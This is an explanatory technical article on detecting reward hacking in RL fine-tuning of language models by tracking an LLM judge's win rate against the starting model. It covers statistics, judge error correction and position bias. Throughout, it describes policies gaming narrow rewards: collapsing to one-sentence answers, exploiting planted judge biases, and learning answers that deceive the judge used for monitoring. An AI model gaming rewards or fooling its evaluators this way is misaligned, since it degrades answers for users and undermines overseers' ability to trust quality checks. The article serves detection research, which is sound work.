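# Using an LLM Judge's Win Rate to Detect Reward Hacking in RL Fine-Tuning

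## Narrow rewards, reward hacking and the purpose of the quality check

Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning trains a language model by trial and error. A model that can already answer questions writes answers to a set of prompts, and an automatic procedure gives each answer a numerical score, called the reward. Training then updates the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This cycle repeats for hundreds or thousands of steps. The model being trained is called the policy, and the frozen copy from before this round of training is called the starting model.

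The reward measures only what its designers could quantify, so a policy can raise it while its answers get worse. Developers therefore often use a win rate as a quality check. They give another language model, the LLM judge, the policy's answer and a baseline answer to the same prompt, usually the starting model's, and ask which is better. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the policy's answer, with ties counting as half. If the reward is rising and the win rate has dropped below 50%, something has probably gone wrong. The check's reliability depends on how training changes the answers and how those changes affect the judge's mistakes.

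### From samples to updates

Many current training runs use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics. For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers, 64 of them in that paper. Each answer gets an "advantage", which is its reward relative to the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

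The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Earlier methods trained a second network, about as large as the policy, to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead.

Suppose a team wants fewer false statements, so it rewards factual precision, the share of an answer's checkable claims that retrieved evidence supports. One prompt asks for a history of the Suez Canal, and the policy writes four answers. The first makes 20 claims, 16 of them supported, and earns a reward of 0.8. The second makes 25 claims, 20 of them supported, and also earns 0.8. The third makes 15 claims, 9 of them supported, and earns 0.6. The fourth consists only of the sentence "The Suez Canal opened in 1869", which is a single supported claim and earns 1.0. Subtracting the group mean of 0.8 and dividing by the standard deviation of about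 0.14 gives advantages of 0, 0, −1.4 and +1.4. The update therefore pushes the policy towards the single sentence and gives no credit to the answer with 20 supported claims. Over thousands of prompts, the policy can earn close to the maximum reward by writing one safe sentence per question.

The usual brake is the KL penalty. KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy has drifted from the starting model. It takes the answers the policy now writes and averages the logarithm of how much likelier each is under the policy than under the starting model. Training then maximises

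expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

where β sets the strength of the brake. With a large β the policy barely moves, and with β at zero it goes wherever the reward leads.

### What a narrow reward leaves out

A narrow reward scores one measurable property of an answer as a substitute for overall quality. Teams use such rewards because nobody has a formula for overall quality and the broader substitutes have flaws of their own. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sort the substitutes into reward models trained on human preferences, fixed rules such as matching a known answer, and LLM judges. They treat all three as proxies for a true reward that no one can measure directly. An LLM judge's overall verdict is a poor proxy for factual accuracy. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues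 (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, argue that even the best models struggle to assess the facts in a long answer because they hallucinate when judging too. Splitting the answer into claims and checking each against search results is slower, but the resulting score has a clear meaning.

A precision reward also has a clear flaw. As Chen, Kulikov and colleagues point out, a response with one correct fact earns the same perfect precision as a response with fifty, and is much easier to produce. A bonus for the number of supported claims fixes this, but a model could then recite the same accurate Wikipedia article in reply to every question. Its answers would consist of filler claims, meaning supported claims that do not address the question.

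Reward hacking means raising the reward through behaviour that does not improve, or even harms, what the designers wanted the reward to measure. It does not require cunning. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists under-investment in unmeasured dimensions of quality as one mechanism of reward hacking, along with cruder ones such as tampering with the test environment. The one-sentence history of the canal is an example of under-investment because it is true but of little use to the person who asked.

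*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) calls a proxy reward unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. It shows formally that narrowing a reward by leaving terms out usually does not make it unhackable. Across all policies that choose their actions with some randomness, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of the two is constant, and a constant reward is useless for training.

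Yet such proxies look sound when a team picks them. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) explains that designers choose a measure that correlates with the true goal over the behaviour they can already see, which is that of some base policy. Among the starting model's ordinary answers about the canal, which are 15 to 25 claims long, higher precision probably does go with a better answer. One-sentence replies are so rare there that they hardly affect the correlation. Training then moves the policy towards these replies, where the correlation fails. The paper therefore defines reward hacking as optimising a correlated proxy in a way that leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. This definition is the best justification for using the starting model's answers as the baseline and a 50% win rate as the threshold.

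Such a comparison is still needed with a KL penalty, because the penalty limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, rewarded answers that contradicted none of the retrieved documents. When the penalty's weight, β, was 0.001, the policy drifted into brief, uninformative replies, and tripling β prevented this. But a strong penalty can also do harm. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training with little penalty reduced the share of hacked answers, but raising β to 0.3 cancelled that benefit and cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. Ackermann and colleagues report that the teams behind the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards.

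### The inference and its two assumptions

The quality check compares the reward with a separate measure of overall quality. If the reward rises while that measure falls, we infer that at least part of the rise came from exploiting the reward.

To see what this takes for granted, write Q for the real quality of the policy's answers, J for the judge's measurement of it, and E for the judge's error, so that J = Q + E. Over a stretch of training,

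change in J = change in Q + change in E.

The team observes the change in J and needs two assumptions to infer the change in Q. The first is that the judge tracks quality, meaning that better answers to these prompts tend to get better verdicts. A judge that cannot tell a sound medical answer from an unsound one may return a win rate near 50% however much Q changes. The second assumption is that the judge's errors are independent of what the training changes, so that E stays constant as the answers change.

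Judge errors that stay constant during training do not distort a measure of change. For this reason, *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) measures hacking as the rise from step 0, which excludes mistakes the judge was already making. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to a pair of judges. They trained a model on medical questions with a cheap judge supplying the reward and had a stronger judge from another company grade the policy every 20 steps. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score kept rising, to 72%. They argue that a fixed bias in either judge would shift its curve by a constant and could not make one curve fall while the other rose.

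A judge that applies the same standard at every step can still have an error that changes during training. Suppose it always scores long answers slightly too high. As a policy trained on precision writes shorter answers, that excess shrinks, and J falls even if readers would be just as happy as before. If training had lengthened the answers, the same judge would have hidden a real loss in quality. A flat or rising win rate is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because a rise in E can offset a fall in Q. Yang and colleagues concede that their test cannot rule out a judge whose errors change with the policy. They also examined which criteria the cheap judge wrongly marked as met and how the answers had changed, and found template-like shortcuts.

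Experiments with deliberately planted flaws support the inference better, because the researchers know where the flaw is. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted biases in a training judge, including one in favour of answers that praise themselves. When the policy found the bias, the biased reward kept rising while the clean reward fell or levelled off. Waiting for a drop in quality can therefore miss hacking. No hacking appeared in two of the settings, perhaps because the policy produced the favoured behaviour too rarely for training to reinforce it.

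### Three readings of a falling win rate

Even if the judge is right that the answers have got worse overall, reward hacking is only one possible explanation. The decline could also be an accepted trade-off between goals or general damage from the training, and each of the three needs a different response.

A trade-off is a loss the team accepts in exchange for a gain. After Chen, Asai and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B for truthfulness, it declined to answer 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of short factual questions. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, but it also declined some questions it would have answered correctly. Many teams would accept that exchange, though a judge that favors complete answers might well score the trained model as worse. Whether a loss counts as a trade-off depends on what the team decided it would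 accept, and that decision means much more if the team made it before the training run.

General damage has little to do with the particular reward. Too many updates, or updates that are too large, can degrade abilities unrelated to the reward and make the model's text incoherent. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) notes that the KL penalty does help with this problem. Gentler training is the right response to general damage, but it mostly delays reward hacking, so a team facing reward hacking has to fix the reward.

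The win rate alone cannot separate these cases, since each can take it below 50%, but tests of skills that the reward does not target can help. When Chen, Asai and colleagues trained the same model on the percentage of supported claims, its score on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark with an LLM judge, fell from 54.7 to 42.2, while its scores in school mathematics and Python coding moved by less than a point. The stable scores make general damage unlikely. Choosing between the other two explanations required reading the answers, which had drifted towards vague or trivially true statements, a change that no team seems likely to have agreed to in advance.

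### From human raters to LLM judges

Researchers were checking optimised rewards against outside opinions before LLM judges existed. In 2020, a team training models to summarise Reddit posts optimised policies against a learned reward model and had people compare the summaries. People liked the results of moderate optimisation, but Laidlaw and colleagues recount that further optimisation eventually produced nonsensical text.

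Human comparisons are expensive, and tracing a whole curve takes a great many of them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score they defined to be the truth. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller proxy models on those labels, and optimised policies against the proxies. The gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and the starting model's average score set at zero, their RL runs fitted the curve

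gold score = d (a − b log d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. A little calculus gives a result that bears on the quality check. The curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1 and returns to zero where log d = a/b, which is about 2.7 times as far out. Gao and colleagues also found that, without a penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grows roughly in proportion to steps. On this curve, a policy whose quality peaks at step 200 does not fall below the starting model until about step 540. A check that looks only for a win rate under 50% would give no warning for the whole of that decline.

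Both assumptions of the quality check hold in this set-up because the gold score is defined as the truth. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that the result might not carry over to real preferences, because reward models tend to share errors, and that their policies were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately.

Researchers still use this design. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated it with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. They concluded that the useful KL budget grows only with the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons behind the proxy, so ten times the data adds about 2.3 units of KL. Meanwhile, researchers have begun using general-purpose LLMs in place of the gold model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train on preference pairs without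 a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's win rates instead of a gold score, and the 2022 curve fitted those too. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is typical of present practice. It uses a large judge to compare answers from before and after RL, and keeps that judge out of training so that its verdicts stay independent of the reward.

That separation no longer guarantees independence. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the 2022 design with the open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. Smaller judges trained on its verdicts supplied the reward. Some of their policies, with only 8 billion parameters, learned to write answers that deceived the gold judge as well. It gave those policies very high scores, so a win rate based on its verdicts would have shown an improvement.

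## How the win rate is computed and how small a drop it can detect

A win rate is the average result of many comparisons. What a 48% win rate means depends on how the team sets up those comparisons, and the team needs enough prompts to distinguish 48% from 50%.

### From a pair of answers to a percentage

The team sets aside prompts that the policy will not see during training. The starting model answers each prompt once, and the team stores these answers as the baseline. At every checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy partway through training), the policy answers the same prompts. A script then fills in a template with the prompt, the two answers labeled A and B, and an instruction to choose the better answer or declare a tie. The judge reads the completed template and returns a verdict.

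Judges tend to favour one position in the template, so the script submits each pair twice and swaps the answers the second time. Suppose the policy answers the Suez Canal prompt with its one safe sentence, and the judge prefers the starting model's longer history in both orders. The policy scores 0 on that prompt. On another prompt the judge chooses answer A both times, whichever model wrote it. The policy then has one win and one loss and scores 0.5, the same as for a declared tie. If vᵢ is the policy's average score over the two orders on prompt i, and there are n prompts, then

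win rate = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

The two best-known public benchmarks of this type, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, each change the basic method. In AlpacaEval, described in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), the judge gives the probability that a model's answer is better, so a verdict of 70% adds 0.7 to the model's total. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built Arena-Hard from 200,000 prompts that users typed into Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on anonymous models' answers. They grouped the prompts by topic, used a language model to rate them for qualities such as specificity and required expertise, and kept two from each of 250 highly rated topics. The Arena-Hard judge writes its own solution before comparing the answers, and a heavy defeat lowers a model's score more than a narrow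 one.

| | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 805 | 500 |
| Baseline | GPT-4 Turbo | an early version of GPT-4 |
| Verdict | probability that the evaluated answer is better | preference on a five-point scale |
| Order of answers | random | both orders, so 1,000 verdicts |
| Result | average probability | win rate from a statistical model fitted to all verdicts |

Dubois and colleagues point out that swapping the two models turns a win rate of w into 100% − w, and that a model compared with itself gets 50%. A team can use the second property to test its own script by having the starting model answer all the prompts a second time and the judge compare the two sets. A result that differs from 50% by more than sampling error points to a fault in the set-up.

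Scripts often mishandle verdicts they cannot read. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that kept rewriting a judge's instructions to bring its ratings of code closer to human ratings. One rewrite replaced the whole scoring rubric with placeholder text. The judge's replies then contained no ratings, and the software silently recorded a 3 out of 5 each time. A constant 3 was closer to the human average than the original judge's 4s and 5s, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the broken instructions. The equivalent mistake in a pairwise comparison is to record unreadable verdicts as ties. If the policy wins 40% of the readable comparisons and a fifth of the verdicts are unreadable, the reported win rate is 42%, with each tie counted as half a win. Garbled answers from a damaged policy may well be causing the unreadable verdicts, in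 which case the script is recording the clearest losses as ties.

Real ties also pull the win rate towards 50%. Early in a run, many of the policy's answers are nearly the same as the starting model's. If the policy wins 80 of 805 prompts, loses 125 and ties 600, its win rate is 47.2%. That is only 2.8 points below 50%, even though the policy lost 61% of the comparisons that had a winner. Publishing the three counts along with the win rate takes little effort and lets readers see how the policy did when there was a winner.

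### Choosing the baseline

The starting model is the natural baseline for the quality check, because a 50% win rate then means the judge sees no overall change in quality from this round of training. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-3-8B-it, an 8-billion-parameter model, for long conversations and used GPT-4 to compare the trained models' replies with those of the original. The weakness of this baseline is that a policy that first improves can then decline for a long time before its win rate falls below 50%, as the 2022 curve showed.

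Using an external model as the opponent, such as the GPT-4 versions in the public benchmarks, makes results comparable between training runs and between teams. But 50% is then no longer the win rate to expect if training changed nothing. A policy that wins 18% of its comparisons with a much stronger model may be better or worse than it was before training. To find out, the team must also measure the starting model's win rate against the same opponent and subtract it, so the result includes the sampling error of both win rates.

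A badly matched opponent also wastes prompts. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) used each of 22 models in turn as the baseline on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard's second version. OpenAI's o3, the strongest, beat every other model on about 500 of them, so those verdicts don't help rank the rest. Middling models worked better as baselines, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise against using a shared external baseline when comparing only two or three models or when a natural baseline exists. Both conditions hold for the quality check.

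The previous checkpoint is a tempting third choice because it shows at once when a policy has started to decline. However, small losses can add up unnoticed. To see how fast, we need a rule for chaining comparisons, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each model i a strength sᵢ and sets

P(i beats j) = e^sᵢ / (e^sᵢ + e^sⱼ)

Rearranging gives ln(P / (1 − P)) = sᵢ − sⱼ. The left side, called the log-odds, equals a difference in strengths, so the log-odds of successive comparisons add up. Suppose each checkpoint wins 49% against the one before it. The log-odds of each comparison are ln(0.49 / 0.51), or about −0.04. After ten checkpoints they total −0.40, which corresponds to a win rate of 1 / (1 + e^0.40), or about 40%, against the starting model. None of the ten comparisons would have raised concern, since it takes roughly 15,500 prompts to distinguish 49% from 50% reliably.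 A direct comparison with the starting model on 805 prompts would clearly show the accumulated loss.

This calculation assumes that the judge's preferences are transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C by a predictable amount. LLM judges satisfy this only roughly. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo compare 20 models on AlpacaEval's prompts. GPT-4 Turbo's own answers won 50% against GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o's won 68% against Claude 3 Opus's. The Bradley–Terry model therefore predicts 68% for GPT-4 Turbo against Claude 3 Opus, but the observed rate was 72%. When the judge saw each pair of answers in both orders, the overall win rates contained no cycles (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A). On single prompts, the judge's preferences among three models were inconsistent in 4.0% of cases when the models were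 far apart in quality and 8.5% when they were close.

Chained win rates are least reliable when the models are close in quality, as the successive checkpoints a team would want to chain are. If each of ten checkpoints wins 49% of comparisons against the one before it, the last might win 40% against the starting model, or 44%, or 37%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker judge, did worse and was inconsistent on more than 20% of prompts whichever models it compared. Both judges are old, and current ones are probably more consistent.

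Some obvious remedies have side effects. Xu and colleagues found that judging both orders made the stronger judge less inconsistent, but letting it declare ties made it more inconsistent. Asking the judge to reason step by step weakened its position bias but produced more inconsistent triples. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning made pairwise verdicts more accurate but less transitive. Scoring each answer separately and comparing the scores avoids the problem, since the ordering of numbers is always transitive, but separate scores have a serious drawback discussed below. For the quality check, the simplest solution is to compare every checkpoint directly with the starting model and use the previous checkpoint only as an extra signal.

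### Sampling error

The chosen prompts are a sample of everything users might ask, and another sample would give a slightly different win rate. When every comparison has a winner, the standard error of a win rate p is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 805 prompts and a win rate near 50%, the standard error is about 1.8 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 3.5 points, so an observed win rate of 48% is compatible with a true win rate from 44.5% to 51.5%.

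Ties make the standard error smaller. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) gives a formula for comparing a model's right and wrong answers before and after fine-tuning, and it carries over to wins and losses. With W wins and L losses among n prompts, the standard error of the win rate becomes

√(W + L − (W − L)² / n) / (2n)

For the run with 80 wins, 125 losses and 600 ties, the standard error is 0.9 points. The observed win rate of 47.2% is therefore more than three standard errors below 50%. Under the simpler formula it would be only 1.6 standard errors below, and the loss would go undetected. An exact test leads to the same conclusion as the smaller standard error. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) recommends setting aside the items on which the original and the changed model score the same and running a one-sided binomial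 test on the rest. If wins and losses were equally likely, the probability of 125 or more losses in the remaining 205 items would be about one in a thousand.

Arena-Hard judges each of its 500 pairs of answers twice, once in each order, but the second verdict mostly repeats the first. If a team treats all 1,000 verdicts as independent, it will calculate an interval of ±3.1 points when the correct figure may be as high as ±4.4. The safe method is to average the two verdicts and count each prompt once.

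A team planning a check must also choose its power, which is the probability that the test detects a loss of a given size when the loss is real. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated that detecting a 55% win rate with 80% power takes 617 comparisons with a winner, if the team accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm in one direction. By symmetry, detecting a 45% win rate takes the same number. If 39% of the comparisons are uninformative, the team needs 1,012 prompts, which is more than either public benchmark has. Li and colleagues cite checkpoints of a single training run as an example of models too similar for a benchmark to separate easily.

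### Ruling out a loss

Suppose the check returns a win rate of 48% on 805 prompts with few ties. This is not significantly below 50%, but the confidence interval includes 45%, so the data are also compatible with a loss of five points. The team therefore can't conclude that training preserved quality. With few enough prompts, the interval would be so wide that almost any policy would pass.

This mistake is widespread in research on model compression. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original. None of the 16 came with a limit, set in advance, on how large a difference would still count as equivalent. In one of Singh's own experiments, two compressed versions of a model scored within 0.6 points of each other on 1,000 school mathematics problems, but showing that they were within two points of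 each other would have taken 2,730 problems. Despite the similar scores, each version solved around 9% of the problems that the other got wrong. A win rate of 50% can likewise result from many improved answers and equally many damaged ones.

A non-inferiority test asks for positive evidence that any loss is small. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) gives the standard form, which needs a margin, m, chosen before the results are in. The null hypothesis is that the new model is worse than the old one by more than the margin. The team rejects it, and accepts the policy, only if the lower confidence bound lies above the limit:

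observed win rate − 1.645 × standard error > 50% − m

The 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided error rate of 5%. If a policy's true win rate is exactly 50%, the number of prompts needed to pass this test 80% of the time is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.25 / m²

Ruling out a 5-point loss takes about 620 prompts, a 3-point loss about 1,720, and a 1-point loss about 15,500. AlpacaEval's 805 prompts are enough to rule out a loss of about 4.4 points, and Arena-Hard's 500 are enough for about 5.6. These numbers are minimums. If the policy's true win rate has slipped to 49%, it is only two points above the 47% limit for a 3-point loss, and ruling out that loss takes almost 3,900 prompts.

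The table gives the readings that would count as evidence for and against a loss, with few ties.

| Prompts | Loss detected if the win rate is below | 5-point loss ruled out if above | 3-point loss ruled out if above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 46.3% | 48.7% | 50.7% |
| 805 | 47.1% | 47.9% | 49.9% |
| 1,720 | 48.0% | 47.0% | 49.0% |

A win rate of 47.5% on 500 prompts is not precise enough to establish that the policy has got worse or to rule out a loss of five points, and the only remedy is more prompts. On 1,720 prompts, the same win rate establishes that the policy has got worse, but by less than five points, and the team has to decide whether that loss is acceptable.

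No formula gives the margin, but it may help to express it as wins and losses. A 5-point loss means ten more losses than wins per hundred prompts. Ties also complicate the choice of margin. Singh found that the number of items needed depends on how often two models differ, and much less on how hard the items are. In the run where only a quarter of the comparisons had a winner, about 440 prompts would be enough to rule out a 3-point loss. But a 3-point loss there would mean losing 62% of the comparisons that had a winner, so the same margin is far more permissive than it would be with few ties.

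Researchers also have to choose the margin before they see the data. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) tested compressed coding models against a margin of three points and states that it chose the margin after seeing the data. Two of the reported results had p-values of 0.051, just over the usual limit of 0.05. A slightly wider margin would have made both pass, so a researcher who already knows the results can pick a margin that changes the conclusion.

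### How judge errors shrink a loss

Everything so far measures what the judge prefers. Suppose that the policy's answer is truly better on 40% of prompts, and that the judge identifies the better answer 75% of the time. The judge prefers the policy's answer on 75% of the prompts where it is better and, by mistake, on 25% of those where it is worse:

0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.45

A true loss of ten points appears as five. More prompts will make the 45% more precise without moving it any closer to 40%.

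The general formula allows for different error rates in the two directions. Let θ be the true win rate and p the win rate the judge reports. Let q₁ be the probability that the judge prefers the policy's answer when that answer is better, and q₀ the probability that it prefers the baseline answer when the baseline is better. Ignoring ties,

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

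In the example this is (0.45 + 0.75 − 1) / 0.5, which returns the true 40%. Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. The difference a judge reports is the true difference multiplied by J. With J at 0.5, ruling out a true loss of three points requires ruling out a reported loss of 1.5, which takes four times as many prompts, almost 6,900.

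In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) adapted the correction to LLM judges. People label a small set of comparisons, the team uses these labels to estimate q₀ and q₁, and the confidence interval accounts for the uncertainty in both estimates. In simulations, the uncorrected interval almost never contained the true value, while the corrected one did about 95% of the time, as it should. They then estimated the win rates of six models on Chatbot Arena, with users' votes as the truth and GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. The correction reduced the bias for all six.

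The correction makes the win rate less precise. Lee and colleagues' corrected intervals on Chatbot Arena were 18 to 27 points wide from end to end, far too wide to detect losses of three or five points. In the example above, with 805 judged prompts and 200 human labels, their formula gives a corrected win rate of 40% ± 14 points, a range that includes 50%. If people instead used those 200 labels to compare the policy directly with the starting model, without a judge, the interval would be about ±7 points.

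Lee and colleagues calculated that correcting the judge's verdicts beats using the human labels alone only if the judge is right at least 85% of the time, assuming it is equally accurate in both directions and the true win rate is near 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the general version of this condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval's easier comparisons. For most quality checks, then, the formula is more useful for planning than for correcting verdicts. A team can use it to estimate roughly how much larger the true loss may be than the observed one.

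### When training changes the error rate

The correction assumes that q₀ and q₁ are the same for the labelled comparisons and the new ones. RL can break this assumption, as the earlier example of answer length showed.

Suppose a team measures the judge's accuracy before training and finds 75% in both directions. The policy then learns a confident, well-organised style that the judge likes. The judge now recognises the policy's better answers 85% of the time but the baseline's better answers only 65% of the time. If the true win rate is 40%, the judge reports

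0.85 × 0.40 + 0.35 × 0.60 = 0.55

and the correction, still using the old accuracy, converts this to (0.55 + 0.75 − 1) / 0.5, or 60%. The policy has lost ten points and the corrected result shows a gain of ten. The change in the judge's behaviour added ten points to the raw win rate, and dividing by J doubled the error.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this failure in real data. Two judges marked answers to MMLU-Pro exam questions as right or wrong for two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In biology, Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but both judges were much worse at marking its answers. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Gemma was 12.7 points behind in the raw verdicts. After a correction that used the same error rates for both models, it was 33 points behind, and the 95% interval excluded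 zero by a wide margin.

Estimating each model's error rates separately removed the false certainty, but the resulting interval ran from −64 to +53 points. Even in mathematics, where the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly between the models and the true gap was only 0.3 points, the shared correction gave the wrong model a clear lead. Fiedler studied right-or-wrong marks on individual answers, but correcting a win rate also involves dividing by J, which amplifies the error in the same way.

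A safer correction uses human labels from the checkpoint under test. People compare the policy's and the baseline's answers on a random subset of the prompts, and the team calculates

corrected win rate = human win rate on the subset + λ × (judge's win rate on all prompts − judge's win rate on the subset)

where λ sets how much weight the judge gets. This is a form of prediction-powered inference, a method for combining a few reliable labels with many cheap ones. When the judge is poor, the best λ is close to zero and the estimate falls back on the human labels, so nothing blows up. In Fiedler's biology test this method at least found the right direction, though at about 14 points it overstated Gemma's lead.

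Lee and colleagues argue for the older correction because the newer one becomes biased if the labelled set contains a different share of good answers from the test set. This bias matters when a team reuses one set of labels for months, but it matters little when people label a random sample of the comparisons the team is evaluating. The two papers mainly differ over what they assume stays fixed, and a stable judge is the less plausible assumption for a policy in the middle of RL. Avoiding that assumption requires fresh labels for every checkpoint the team wants to correct.

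### Checking the judge against human labels

A team needs to know how accurate its judge is even if it applies no correction. The usual measure, the correlation between the judge's scores and reference scores across all answers, can overstate how well the judge compares answers to the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 across all answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Picking the answer GPT-5 scored highest for each prompt achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choices would have achieved.

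This happens because some prompts lead to poor answers from every model. A judge that gives those answers low scores will agree well with the reference scores overall, even if it can barely tell two answers to the same prompt apart. In Landesberg's data, about three quarters of the variation in the judge's scores was between prompts. The quality check depends entirely on comparisons within a prompt, so overall correlation is the wrong measure for validating the judge.

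Scoring answers separately was a large part of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and two answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time. Landesberg then had the same judge compare 7,000 pairs of answers directly. Ties fell from 60% to 4%, and the gain from choosing the judge's favourite rose from 21% to 61% of the maximum. The pairs included 500 easy ones with a deliberately unhelpful answer, which raised the figures for both methods. But when the reference preferred one answer and separate scoring had produced a tie, the direct comparison nearly always picked a winner, and it was the right one 78.5% of the time. This is good evidence for showing the judge both answers together, even though its preferences among three answers are occasionally inconsistent.

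Accuracy also depended on how different the answers were. On those formerly tied pairs, it ranged from 66% for pairs with similar reference scores to 94% for pairs with very different ones. A judge validated on pairs from very different models may therefore be much less accurate when comparing a policy with its own starting model. At 66% accuracy, a true win rate of 40% appears as about 47%, which a check on 805 prompts would often fail to distinguish from 50%.

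The labelled pairs should therefore come from the policy and the starting model, both early and late in the run, and there should be many of them. With 200 pairs, an estimated accuracy of 75% has a 95% interval of about ±6 points. Comparing two such estimates, one from early in the run and one from late, reliably detects only changes of about nine points or more, and smaller changes are enough to make a correction inaccurate.

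### Testing many checkpoints

Running the check at 20 checkpoints makes a false alarm more likely than running it once. If training did no harm and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The real figure is lower because neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other and the tests share the same prompts and baseline answers, but it is still well above 5%.

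The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 tests on 805 prompts, the alarm threshold drops from 47.1% to about 45%. A policy whose true win rate has fallen to 45% will then set off the alarm at any given checkpoint only about half the time. Holm's method keeps the same guarantee against false alarms and misses somewhat fewer real losses. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* applied Holm's method to all 276 pairs of its 24 model files because it had picked the interesting pairs after looking at the results.

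A looser standard may suit routine checks better. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, so it allows an occasional false alarm but misses fewer real losses. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei et al., 2026) used a version of it to test reward models under ten kinds of disturbance, such as typos in the prompt. It declared a reward model unsuitable only when the deterioration was both statistically significant and larger than a margin set by the user. The margin is useful for a quality check with thousands of prompts, where even a trivial drop can be statistically significant.

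Repeated testing can also make a policy look better than it is. If 20 checkpoints all have a true win rate of 50%, and their errors are independent, the best of them will score about 53.3% on 805 prompts. A team that released that checkpoint and reported its score would be reporting a 3.3-point gain that came from chance. With enough checkpoints, one will probably pass the non-inferiority test by chance too. A fair test of the chosen checkpoint needs prompts that weren't used to choose it.

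## Biases of LLM judges and how they distort the comparison

Adding more prompts to the comparison cannot remove a judge's biases. These biases distort the quality check most when training changes a feature of the answers that influences the judge's verdicts.

### Order of presentation

LLM judges can be strongly biased towards one position in the template. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four language models summarise 200 science articles from the Guardian and made the summaries about equally long. Four LLM judges then compared the summaries in both orders. When the judges had to name a winner, swapping the order reversed 24% to 53% of their verdicts, depending on the judge and the layout of the template.

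The layout also affected which position had the advantage. When the article was printed above the two summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first in both orders on 52% of pairs, and whichever came second in both orders on 1%. When the article was below them, it favoured the second position instead. The summary next to the article had the advantage in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout. Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges rely on position when they struggle to tell which summary is better, which fits the results but remains unproven.

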